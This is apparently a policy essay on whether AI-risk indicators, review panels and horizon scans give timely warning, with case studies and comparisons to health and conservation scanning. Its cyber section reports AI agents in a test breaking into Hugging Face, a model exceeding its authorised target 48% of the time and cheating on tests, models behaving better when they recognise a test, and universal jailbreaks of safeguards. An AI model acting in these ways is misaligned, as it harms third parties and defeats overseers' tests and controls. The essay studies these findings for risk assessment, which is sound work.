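A half-year delay is serious in AI, since time horizons grow more than threefold in that time at the rate METR currently estimates. Rating agencies can also assume that many setbacks are temporary, because companies often recover from a bad year. But AI capabilities seldom decline, so a real rise in an indicator is much more likely to be permanent. Reviewers of AI therefore have less reason to wait for a trend to reverse, though they still have to rule out a faulty test.

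Rating agencies also publicly warn investors that a grade is under review before deciding whether to change it. An AI panel could similarly place a finding "on watch" after one positive test and change it after a second. However, officials might treat all watch notices as alarms or learn to ignore them.

### Rules that steady a judgement, and what they cost

With a bar for revising, the panel changes its finding only when the evidence has changed by a set amount. The panel could require two positives in a row or apply a stricter standard to each test. If monthly tests are independent, a false-alarm chance of 0.43% per test keeps the chance of at least one false alarm in a year at 5%. If the errors are also normally distributed, this stricter standard lowers the chance that one test detects the crossing in the earlier example from 80% to about 44%. Detection then takes 1.8 months on average,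 compared with 0.8 under the looser standard. The panel also needs an exception for evidence so strong that waiting would be foolish, such as a break-in that has already happened.

The panel can require stronger evidence to withdraw an alarm than to raise one, because missing a real danger usually does more harm than keeping a precaution too long. Suppose the panel withdrew its alarm after one negative monthly test. If the danger was real and each test had a 20% chance of missing it, the panel would wrongly withdraw the alarm after five months on average. If it required three negatives in a row, that would take about 13 years on average. However, a false alarm would last a little over three months instead of about one, during which a company might have to keep a harmless model off the market. The protection would again be much weaker if one miss made another more likely.

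Changelogs help readers tell whether an estimate changed because the method was revised or because AI capabilities changed. In its January post, METR lists old and new estimates side by side, with the number of tasks added, removed and changed. It also keeps the original series on its results page. To compare estimates properly, reviewers have to measure old systems again with the new method, which takes staff time and isn't always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

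Anchor questions keep the same wording in every round, as LEAP's question about AI's importance did. They take up space in a survey or test, and they can become outdated. A question about when AI will manage three-hour tasks is no use once AI can do them. Reviewers can run an old question alongside its replacement for a round or two to see how the answers compare, but experts then have to answer both.

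Overlapping panels replace members gradually, which reduces the shifts in a panel's average judgement caused by turnover alone. Suppose experts' probabilities for some event have a standard deviation of 20 points. If a body replaced all 20 members of a panel at once, the difference between the old and new averages would have a standard deviation of about six points, even if nobody had changed their mind. Replacing five at a time would halve that to about three. The EU appointed all 60 members of its Scientific Panel on the same day for two-year terms, so the panel's membership could change sharply in 2028 unless the EU reappoints many of them.

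Gradual replacement also preserves the old members' blind spots, and newcomers may defer to colleagues who have already published their judgements. A panel can limit this by asking new members for a private judgement before they see the last report, as in the first round of a Delphi exercise. It can then publish separate averages for continuing members and for the whole panel. This sacrifices some anonymity, because in a small panel a gap between the two averages could reveal what the newcomers think.

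## Whether the indicators have given warning in time

A panel with stable judgements can still learn of a danger too late if its indicator moves only once the danger has arrived. The record of indicators of AI danger goes back only to about 2023, and most of the catastrophes that worry reviewers have not happened. If a company adds safeguards after an indicator rises and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented one or the alarm was false. But the record shows when each indicator moved, whether smaller harms came before or after that, and who acted.

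### Mathematics and the problem of full marks

Mathematics is a harmless first example, and a clear one because anyone can compare test scores with the dates on which AI solved open problems. When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later reached about 75%, and by June Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 88%.

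In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and solved the last problem there that no AI had solved, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch declared the tier saturated. It had revised the problems since the earlier score of 5%, so the two scores don't come from exactly the same test.

The scores rose before the most famous results. In July 2026 Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, by finding a counterexample, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Fable's 88% score came about one month before the first result and five months before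 the second.

A panel that reviews infrequently would have had little warning. If it had tested Anthropic's models every six months, it could have gone straight from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, and the score would have risen from too low to worry anyone to close to the maximum between one review and the next.

Saturation also distorts the trend in a series of reviews. When the top score rose from 88% to 97.6%, the odds that the best model would solve a given problem went from about 7 to 1 to about 41 to 1, yet the rise looks like a slowdown after the larger gains before it. The test can now register almost no further improvement, so a panel that kept using it would report "no change" in every edition, however much AI improved.

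Test-makers usually respond with a harder test. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 significant problems, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were still open in August 2026. The problems are written in the language of the proof checker Lean, and an AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. No developer could have trained a model on the answers, because none were known. But a new test starts a new data series, so a score of 10% on it could not be plotted on the same chart as 97.6% on the old test.

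Adding tasks to an existing test can change what it measures. METR (2026) attributed part of the shift in its January estimates to a lack of rigid criteria for choosing new tasks, and concluded that evaluators need to define the range of tasks they want to measure.

The software around a model can also determine whether a test is saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, using an adapter made for OpenAI's models. With the standard software, Astra scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Reviewers need the lower figure to compare companies, but the higher one is probably more useful for judging danger, since a determined attacker would also put effort into the set-up.

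The mathematics case supports testing directly for the capability, as long as evaluators test often while scores are mid-range and prepare the next test before they need it.

### Why METR finds AI harder to measure

The time horizon has no maximum score, but METR can measure it only if it has tasks that the best models fail. By March 2026, METR was running short of such tasks. METR (2026) explained that its results increasingly depended on how its staff analysed the data. They had just corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following a few results too closely. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected those of earlier models less.

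*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. The range was wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons take more than 13 months to grow from 5 hours to 66, so a reviewer could have misjudged AI progress by more than a year.

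METR added much longer tasks for its November update. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that they usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the coding and optimisation tasks.

This makes human performance less useful for measuring AI. Nobody finished some of the hardest tasks, so METR has to estimate how long they would take a person. It also averages only the times of successful attempts. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for the failures would raise the time horizons by 28–47%. Better human data is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would mean paying for 3,200 hours of specialists' work.

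METR's other new tasks call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at one of them, which was scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to train models on work that a computer can't mark automatically, so models may take longer to reach top scores on these tasks. But without automatic marking, experts may have to grade the answers and may disagree about them, which makes the tasks slow and costly to use as an indicator.

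The time horizon has worked fairly well as a general early indicator. It showed from early 2025 that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing exponentially, and other researchers' reanalyses of the data have supported the estimated growth rate. They have given much less support to the estimates of how long a task AI can handle at a given time, so the time horizon is a better guide to how often a panel should meet than to whether AI has reached a particular capability threshold.

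### Biology: enough evidence for one company to act

Scores on the quick biology tests rose early. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute asked models and people with PhDs more than 280 open-ended biology questions. The experts scored 38%, a baseline that models first beat in early 2024. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60% above it.

The institute also tested skills closer to laboratory work. In late 2024 models began to write feasible protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and laboratory trials confirmed that a selection of them could work. With a leading model, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus that they had with only the internet. For example, if 20% succeeded with only the internet, about 54% would succeed with a model. Models still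 failed at other steps. They could find the pieces of DNA for a plasmid, a small circle of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put the whole design together.

Anthropic introduced its "ASL-3" protections as a precaution in May 2025, more than a year after models surpassed the institute's experts. The protections include stronger security against theft of the model, as well as programs called classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. In February 2026, even after the slow laboratory trial, Anthropic still described biology as a "zone of ambiguity".

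Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it would have evidence to persuade other companies and governments to take the same precautions. Some companies did adopt similar classifiers, but Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty made a weak case for industry-wide action and that governments had moved slowly. It then rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for everyone.

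So the same evidence was strong enough for one decision but too weak for another. Anthropic could afford the classifiers and needed nobody's permission to install them. A government that imposes costs on a whole industry has to convince people who would rather not pay and can point to every gap in the evidence. Reviewers who set a threshold should ask who would have to act on it, because a collective response may need stronger proof, and therefore more time, than a company's own precaution.

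Biology offers the strongest case for watching precursors. Scores for knowledge and protocol writing rose while precautions were still easy to take, whereas the more realistic laboratory trial finished too late to settle any questions about the newest models. But the precursors couldn't show how near the danger was. Preparation also helped. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop the classifiers, so they were ready to turn on when the evidence became ambiguous.

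### Cyberattack: did the tests lead or follow?

The UK institute sorts its cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert, so scores at a harder level can start to rise as scores at an easier one approach the maximum. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten. The table lists the institute's results alongside what governments and companies did.

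| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | The best models complete cyber tasks that would take an expert less than ten minutes |
| Early 2024 | Models complete just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks |
| 2025 | Models complete 50% of apprentice-level tasks, and one model completes expert-level tasks for the first time |
| December 2025 | The UK institute publishes these results |
| May to July 2026 | AI agents in a test at OpenAI break into Hugging Face |
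| 2 June 2026 | President Trump orders agencies to create a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities |
| 30 June 2026 | The US government lifts restrictions it had placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 over cyber capabilities |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public after a preview limited to "trusted partners" at the government's request |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability |

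The tests showed AI's cyber abilities improving before the American restrictions. Scores had been rising for about two years by then, and the institute had published them about six months earlier. The tests were a less reliable guide to the pace of improvement. The institute estimated that the length of cyber task AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this doubling time an upper bound, meaning that progress could be faster. An official who ignored that caution would have expected AI to go from one-hour tasks in mid-2025 to three-hour tasks a year later. At the rate METR later estimated, using a different and mostly software-based set of tasks, AI would go from one-hour to ten-hour tasks over the same year.

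The timing was mixed for individual models. Fable 5 was already in use when the government asked Anthropic to restrict access to it and to Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The government intervened before GPT-5.6's public release and delayed it by about two weeks. It cited concerns about cyber capabilities both times, but the official threshold is classified, so outsiders can't tell which test results prompted either request. Officials may have been reacting to the arrival of Fable 5 itself.

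One indicator clearly gave warning in time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the UK institute tested the safeguards against its use for hacking. Within hours, the testers found universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's protections that work across a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with them before the public release. The evaluators tested a finished model for a specific weakness and, before anyone outside could exploit it, told the company that could fix it.

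Before the break-in at Hugging Face, tests had shown that AI was getting better at hacking, but they had not measured how often an agent with a difficult task would attack an unauthorised target. OpenAI built a test of this only after the incident. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, so a low rate of misbehaviour is weaker evidence of safety than a high rate is of danger.

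METR did report a related problem, that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in tests more than any other public model METR had assessed. The Center for AI Safety relayed this in July, after the break-in. METR's result supported the lesson of the incident but came too late to warn of it.

The incident also seems to have changed behaviour more quickly than two years of rising test scores. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented effort on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and that growth picked up significantly after its response to Hugging Face. This supports watching incidents, because they persuade people and reveal what the tests left out, but in this case the evidence came from a break-in at another company.

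But the cyber case most strongly supports those who would start from the response plan. The tests had given the US government plenty of time, but it had no settled procedure for using it. The June order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for access to models before release, by which time the government was already restricting models case by case. If officials had held a rehearsal in 2024 for the release of a powerful hacking model, they might have discovered that they lacked a procedure, even without a forecast of when such a model would appear.

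Since then, GPT-6 Astra has scored full marks on the next indicator, ExploitBench, so that test can't show whether Astra's successors are more dangerous. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability "Critical" under its own safety standards and restricted requests that could lead to advanced attacks.

### The compute threshold grows old

A compute threshold can give earlier notice than any test, but the significance of exceeding a fixed threshold changes over time. Only a handful of models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations at first, but it may soon cover hundreds, the number the Code's chairs warned of.

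*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that needed 10^25 operations in 2024 would need about 10^24 two years later at the slow rate and about 3 × 10^21 at the fast one.

Over time, the threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier, more than the AI Office's small staff could examine closely. It also becomes easier to train a dangerous model that stays below the threshold. Raising the threshold would help with the first problem but make the second worse, and lowering it would do the reverse.

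The Act allows the Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes, and to designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission kept the figure at 10^25 in its July 2025 guidelines for companies, issued shortly before the duties took effect. The power to designate individual models is probably more useful, since it doesn't depend on finding a single threshold that covers the right models.

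Figures from OpenAI show how much a reviewer could miss by concentrating on the early stages of training. The company published the perplexity of its models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For a passage of N tokens, or word fragments, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

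The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. In much the same period, models went from completing one in ten of the UK institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks to completing half. Someone who watched only pretraining would have found little to worry about. Perplexity has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3, so it may be more informative now.

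OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a common measure for the industry. Unlike raw compute, it would reflect gains in efficiency. But companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. OpenAI also admits that it used a small amount of text for the measurement, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this sort of artefact explains the shape of the curve. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has also pointed out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Until someone can make such predictions, regulators have no principled way to set a threshold.

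This weakens the case for having reviewers watch inputs. Compute is still an easy way to choose which models to test, particularly before training begins, but the threshold needs regular revision, and reviewers need some way to catch models that fall below it.

### Automated research: a threshold that may already be behind

In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the part of its threshold for automated AI research that concerns AI progress at double the earlier rate. In the same week, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the estimate with Anthropic's definition and concluded that the company had probably already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study or see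 the unredacted version.

According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. But its researchers rely heavily on AI agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. The median researcher also said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months.

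Staff can evidently use AI much more without their research speeding up to match. Researchers may spend the time they save on extra experiments that add little, or wait for computers to run the ones they have. An indicator based on how much staff use AI would have suggested a dramatic acceleration at OpenAI, while one based on results suggested a modest one. Reviewers need both indicators but should give more weight to results, because the danger comes from faster progress.

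The two companies may really differ, or they may have measured different things. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The lead time is also disputed. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Sceptics reply that recent gains depended on huge increases in spending and computing power that may not continue, and that progress on tests may not carry over to real work.

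The precursor has moved before the danger, as it should, but estimates of the time remaining range from months to many years. This weakness of precursors is at its most serious here, because a government that needs a year to prepare can't safely wait until the estimates agree.

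## Whether periodic scans pick out the dangers that matter

A panel that reports on time and makes consistent judgements is of little use if it watches the wrong dangers. Two figures measure how well a panel chooses. The *hit rate* is the share of listed issues that later mattered, and the *catch rate* is the share of the issues that later mattered which the panel had listed. A panel that lists one obvious danger can have a perfect hit rate but a very low catch rate. People who check old scans usually measure only the hit rate, because the panel's list is published but nobody keeps a list of what it missed.

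### The first conservation scan, ten years on

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) revisited the 15 topics from the first annual conservation scan, done in 2009. They reviewed what had happened on each topic, counted the scientific papers and news articles that mentioned it before and after the scan, and used a version of the Delphi method to score how much its importance had changed.

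Five topics had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged. Some of the topics that had widespread effects were obscure at the time. In a 2010 survey of conservation organisations, 77% of respondents had not heard of the microplastics issue and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat.

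Five successes out of 15 is a respectable hit rate, but 15 topics are too few to measure it well. The result is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, assuming the method would produce similar lists each year. The scan's organisers were also largely judging their own work. Counting articles is more objective than scoring importance, though the scan itself may have prompted some of them.

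The check did not cover important issues that the panel had failed to list. The rejected candidates would be an easy place to look for them. The 2026 scan began with 96 candidates and published 15. If a third of the rejected topics also had widespread effects, the same proportion as the five out of 15 listed topics, the panel's scoring would have added nothing.

People who list emerging technologies rarely publish what they left out. Andrew Maynard, who had drawn up a list similar to the one in the blog post *Ten emerging technology trends to watch in the 2010s* (2009), did so in a comment under that post. Maynard wrote that AI had nearly made the top ten but still seemed some way from having a major impact, and added, "I could easily be wrong on this one". Without that comment, a reader of Maynard's list could not tell whether Maynard had rejected AI or never considered it.

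### What health services can count

Health services scan for new medicines so they can budget and prepare for them. Every medicine has to go through a regulator, so researchers have a complete record of what arrived and can use it to count what the scanners missed.

Researchers have done such a check on Sweden's early-warning system for new medicines. The Swedish scanners identified all 253 relevant new medicines that the European Medicines Agency processed between 2010 and 2015. They chose 71 for an early assessment report, which typically appeared about three months before approval. The researchers, who had no part in those choices, then looked up the sales figures. They counted a medicine as having a large economic impact if it sold more than €4 million in its second year, about 0.1% of Sweden's annual spending on medicines.

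| | Large economic impact | No large impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for an early report | 16 | 55 | 71 |
| Not chosen | 5 | 177 | 182 |
| Total | 21 | 232 | 253 |

The scanners caught 16 of the 21 expensive medicines, a catch rate of 76%. If they had picked 71 medicines at random, they would have caught about six. Their hit rate was only 23%, but the other reports weren't necessarily wasted, because the scanners also chose medicines for reasons other than cost, such as safety or a new way of treating a disease. They had left out the five expensive medicines they missed because similar ones already had reports or were on the market.

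A low hit rate is acceptable in exchange for a high catch rate when a miss would be disastrous and each extra item takes few resources to watch. Reviewers of AI can't calculate a catch rate this way, because no regulator has a full list of AI dangers. Instead, an outside body could list each year's worst AI incidents and check whether the previous year's reviews had warned of anything similar.

Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012), in *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, used a related method for England's scanning centre, judging which drugs were likely to matter from databases kept by the centre's users and foreign partners. With either method, a danger counts as missed only if somebody else has noticed it.

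Scanners can also misjudge the timing of developments they correctly foresee. Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, compared drug companies' predicted approval dates with the actual dates. Of 108 predictions, 24% were right to within a month, 55% were too early and 21% were too late. Accuracy improved only slightly as the date approached, from 20% for predictions made more than two years ahead to 27% for later ones. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of the later predictions as almost two-thirds, but its table shows that this is the share of *accurate* predictions that companies made in the last two years.

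These companies were forecasting the progress of their own products, through a process with legal time limits. Reviewers of AI usually know less about the products and have no such timetable, so they should be slow to drop a danger from the list just because it has not appeared when they expected.

Some hit rates measure only whether the organisation receiving a scan's topics accepted them. England's current scanning service sent 693 topics to NICE, the body that advises the health service on which treatments to fund, between April 2017 and October 2021. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) reports that NICE prioritised 94% of them. By November 2021, however, about 20% of the topics had been suspended or terminated, mostly because a company had withdrawn its application or chosen not to submit evidence. The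 scanners had no routine way of tracking such decisions. A review of AI could similarly miss a company's sudden decision to publish a model's weights.

### Two panels, one field

If two panels scan the same field separately, comparing their lists can show how much each one missed. Suppose each panel finds 20 issues and eight are on both lists. The second panel has found eight of the first panel's 20, or 40%. If it is equally good at finding everything else, its 20 issues are 40% of the total, so the total is about 50. Together the panels have found 32, so about 18 remain unfound. In general, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of issues on both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

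The estimate assumes that the panels work independently. If their members read the same news and know the same people, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Organisers should also compare the candidate lists from before scoring, since the final lists leave out issues that the panels found and rejected.

The nearest real example comes from biological engineering. In 2017, Wintle and colleagues published a list of 20 issues chosen by a panel of 27 people. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* repeated the method with a broader panel of 38. Both lists included vaccines made in plants and uses of the microbiome (the microbes that live in a body or soil). The overlap can't be used to estimate what both scans missed, because they were three years apart and the second panel could read the first list. Other comparisons are also difficult because the field has no standard for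 reporting how scanners find, select and rank issues, as *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points out.

The second scan shows what became of some of the earlier choices. The 2017 panel had listed "platform technologies" for responding to pandemics, which let researchers adapt an existing vaccine design to a new disease, and had put them more than ten years away. By 2020, many of the COVID-19 vaccines in testing used platforms developed for diseases such as influenza and Ebola. The panel had picked an important issue, but a government that relied on its date would have prepared far too late.

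### What the British government wrote in 2023

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* dates from October 2023, so its statements can now be compared with later events. Officials wrote it for the Bletchley Park summit to describe what the most capable general-purpose AI could do and what risks it might bring. The table covers five of its statements.

| Statement in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
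|---|---|
| AI agents struggle with most tasks and often get stuck in loops | METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, mostly on software tasks |
| AI gives cyberattackers limited help, though this should increase | AI agents in a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face |
| It is unclear whether AI adds anything to web search for someone seeking a biological weapon | In the UK AI Security Institute's study, AI helped novices write virus-recovery protocols far more than the internet alone did, but evidence from practical laboratory work remained ambiguous |
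| AI research is mostly not automated | Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August |
| Catastrophic loss of control is a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk | The UN's scientific panel found that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory, though people stopped the agents |

After three years, the paper's descriptions of what AI could do are predictably out of date, but its warnings about where AI was heading have held up much better. The paper predicted that AI would give attackers more help and suggested that agents might eventually carry out cyberattacks by themselves. It also warned that automating AI research could leave less time to prepare, and that models could be more capable than tests indicated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI is now improving faster than the benchmarks meant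 to measure it.

The statement that AI research is "mostly non-automated" may still be literally true. If Claude leads 26% of the work at Anthropic, people lead most of the rest. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement. But an official who read the statement in 2026 would get a poor idea of how quickly AI research was being automated.

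The paper has a good record partly because it covered so much. It discussed disinformation, bias, jobs and market power as well as weapons and loss of control, and most of its warnings were undated claims that something "could" or "may" happen. Such warnings are hard to get wrong, but they gave governments little help in deciding which danger to prepare for first.

The paper omitted the possibility that a model might recognise a test and behave differently during it. It explained that tests can't cover every situation and that language models can lie in simple games, but it did not connect the two. By 2025, Bengio's team was reporting that models increasingly recognised tests. This problem affects the evidence on every other danger in the table, so it probably matters more than several of the risks the paper listed.

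### Predictions with a deadline

Dated predictions are easier to grade. The annual State of AI Report (2026), which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the team grades them in the following edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the team counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The team gives a reason for every grade and does not edit the predictions' wording after publication.

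The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses and 67% if they count as hits. The gap is wider for the 2025 predictions, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, for a rate of either 20% or 70%. The team grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

It scored 75% on predictions about what companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% on both geopolitics and investment, counting partial hits as half. These differences are rough because geopolitics and investment had just four predictions each. Many of the misses came from bad timing. In 2018 the team predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The team marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

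A one-year deadline is a fair test of a forecaster but a harsh one for a horizon scan, because an early warning can still be useful. Officials would have benefited from thinking about chips in 2018, even though that was three years early. A panel that wants to be graded on dates and still include distant dangers can give each danger a probability for several periods, such as one, three and ten years.

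The predictions also give little evidence of whether the team picked the most important dangers. Only three of the predictions in its breakdown by subject concerned safety, and dangers it made no predictions about don't affect its track record. One of its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is more useful to a security official, because it is about an AI-led cyberattack that steals the complete weights of a closed model. If this happens, at least one public list will have included it.

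### Dangers that the rules leave out

A panel can also miss a danger because its rules exclude it. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, the basis for its public risk register, leaves out dangers that fall beyond its two-year horizon or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year.

Both limits have sensible purposes. Ministers can prepare for only so many crises, and without limits officials would have to assess too many speculative disasters. A short horizon also keeps departments focused on risks they can estimate with some confidence.

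The register's horizon limits how much warning it can give. If a danger comes within the horizon H just after a coverage date, it won't be listed until a full cadence C and publication lag L have passed. That leaves H − C − L in which to act. With a two-year horizon, yearly revisions and a two-month lag, a government could have as little as ten months. A defence that took two years to build would never be ready in time, even if officials had predicted the danger's arrival date perfectly.

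The likelihood floor causes a different problem, because officials need a single number to apply it, and the result can depend on how they combine experts' estimates. Suppose one expert gives a new AI danger a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year and another gives it 1 in 10 million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 20,000, which puts the danger on the register. The geometric mean, which people often use for estimates that differ by large factors, is about 1 in 316,000, which keeps it off. Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts now place severe AI risks well above the floor.

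They also point out that the British system treats AI as a "chronic" driver, which gradually makes other risks worse, rather than an acute risk that could cause a sudden crisis. That classification fits AI's effect on jobs or fraud, but it fits the break-in at Hugging Face poorly, because somebody had to find the agents and stop them.

Reviews of AI also have exclusions. The UN panel's mandate leaves out military AI, and the British paper of 2023 left out powerful systems with a narrow purpose, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The paper did cover part of that danger by discussing how chatbots might make such tools easier to use. Organisers can reduce the harm from exclusions by keeping a separate list of what was left out, why, and when to reconsider it. The list could fit on a single page, and checking it would take far less work than assessing each danger in full.

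### Do scans only repeat what experts already fear?

A sceptic could argue that an expert scan mostly surveys what experts already worry about. Panellists submit issues that they or their contacts know about, then favour those that colleagues also find plausible. *Trouble on the horizon*, a study of scanning for invasive species, warns that a team without a wide range of expertise may notice change only in familiar fields and fail to recognise outlying events.

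AI reviews also share experts. Bengio helps lead both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, and he commented on the 2023 British paper, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among groups with no experts in common.

The record partly supports this criticism. The dangers in the British paper were already familiar to people who studied AI risk, and it omitted a problem that later became central to testing. But familiar dangers can still be real. Attacks by AI agents and the automation of research were both on the 2023 list, and both became much more pressing, so a panel that had dropped them for lack of novelty would have done worse.

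Supporters of scans reply that a list is useful even if specialists already know everything on it, because the people who have to act are often not specialists. Most of the conservation organisations surveyed in 2010 had not heard of microplastics as an issue, although some scientists had. By 2018 awareness had risen, and more of the organisations were working on it. Similarly, policymakers admitted that Sovaldi, an expensive hepatitis C medicine, caught them unprepared when it arrived in 2014, although Sweden's scanners had already chosen it for an early report.

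These cases don't prove that the lists caused the attention. News coverage of microplastics grew enormously over those years, and the organisations would surely have heard of them anyway. Being on a list doesn't guarantee attention either. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* found that some questions that people considered highly relevant, including ones about freshwater ecosystems and about whether conservation measures work, had received relatively few review publications in the following decade.

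In *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) make the broader complaint that researchers studying invasive species rarely compare what happened after a warning with what would have happened without it. Scanners can claim a success when a species on their list turns up, but without that comparison they can't show that the warning prevented any harm.

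The case for shared attention is therefore plausible but largely untested. It is strongest where organisers plan the follow-up as part of the scan. Antarctic researchers reduced about 1,000 submitted questions to 80 priorities, then brought 60 experts together to work out the technology, transport and money the research would need. National Antarctic programmes have since used the results to set their goals. American officials, by contrast, had no plan for acting on the rising scores in cyber tests.

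Organisers could test whether follow-up helps by taking a group of issues with similar scores and choosing half at random for a workshop with the officials responsible. They would publish all the issues as usual and, a year later, compare how many in each half had a budget, a plan and someone in charge. The gravest dangers should get a workshop in any case, so organisers would have to leave them out of the test.
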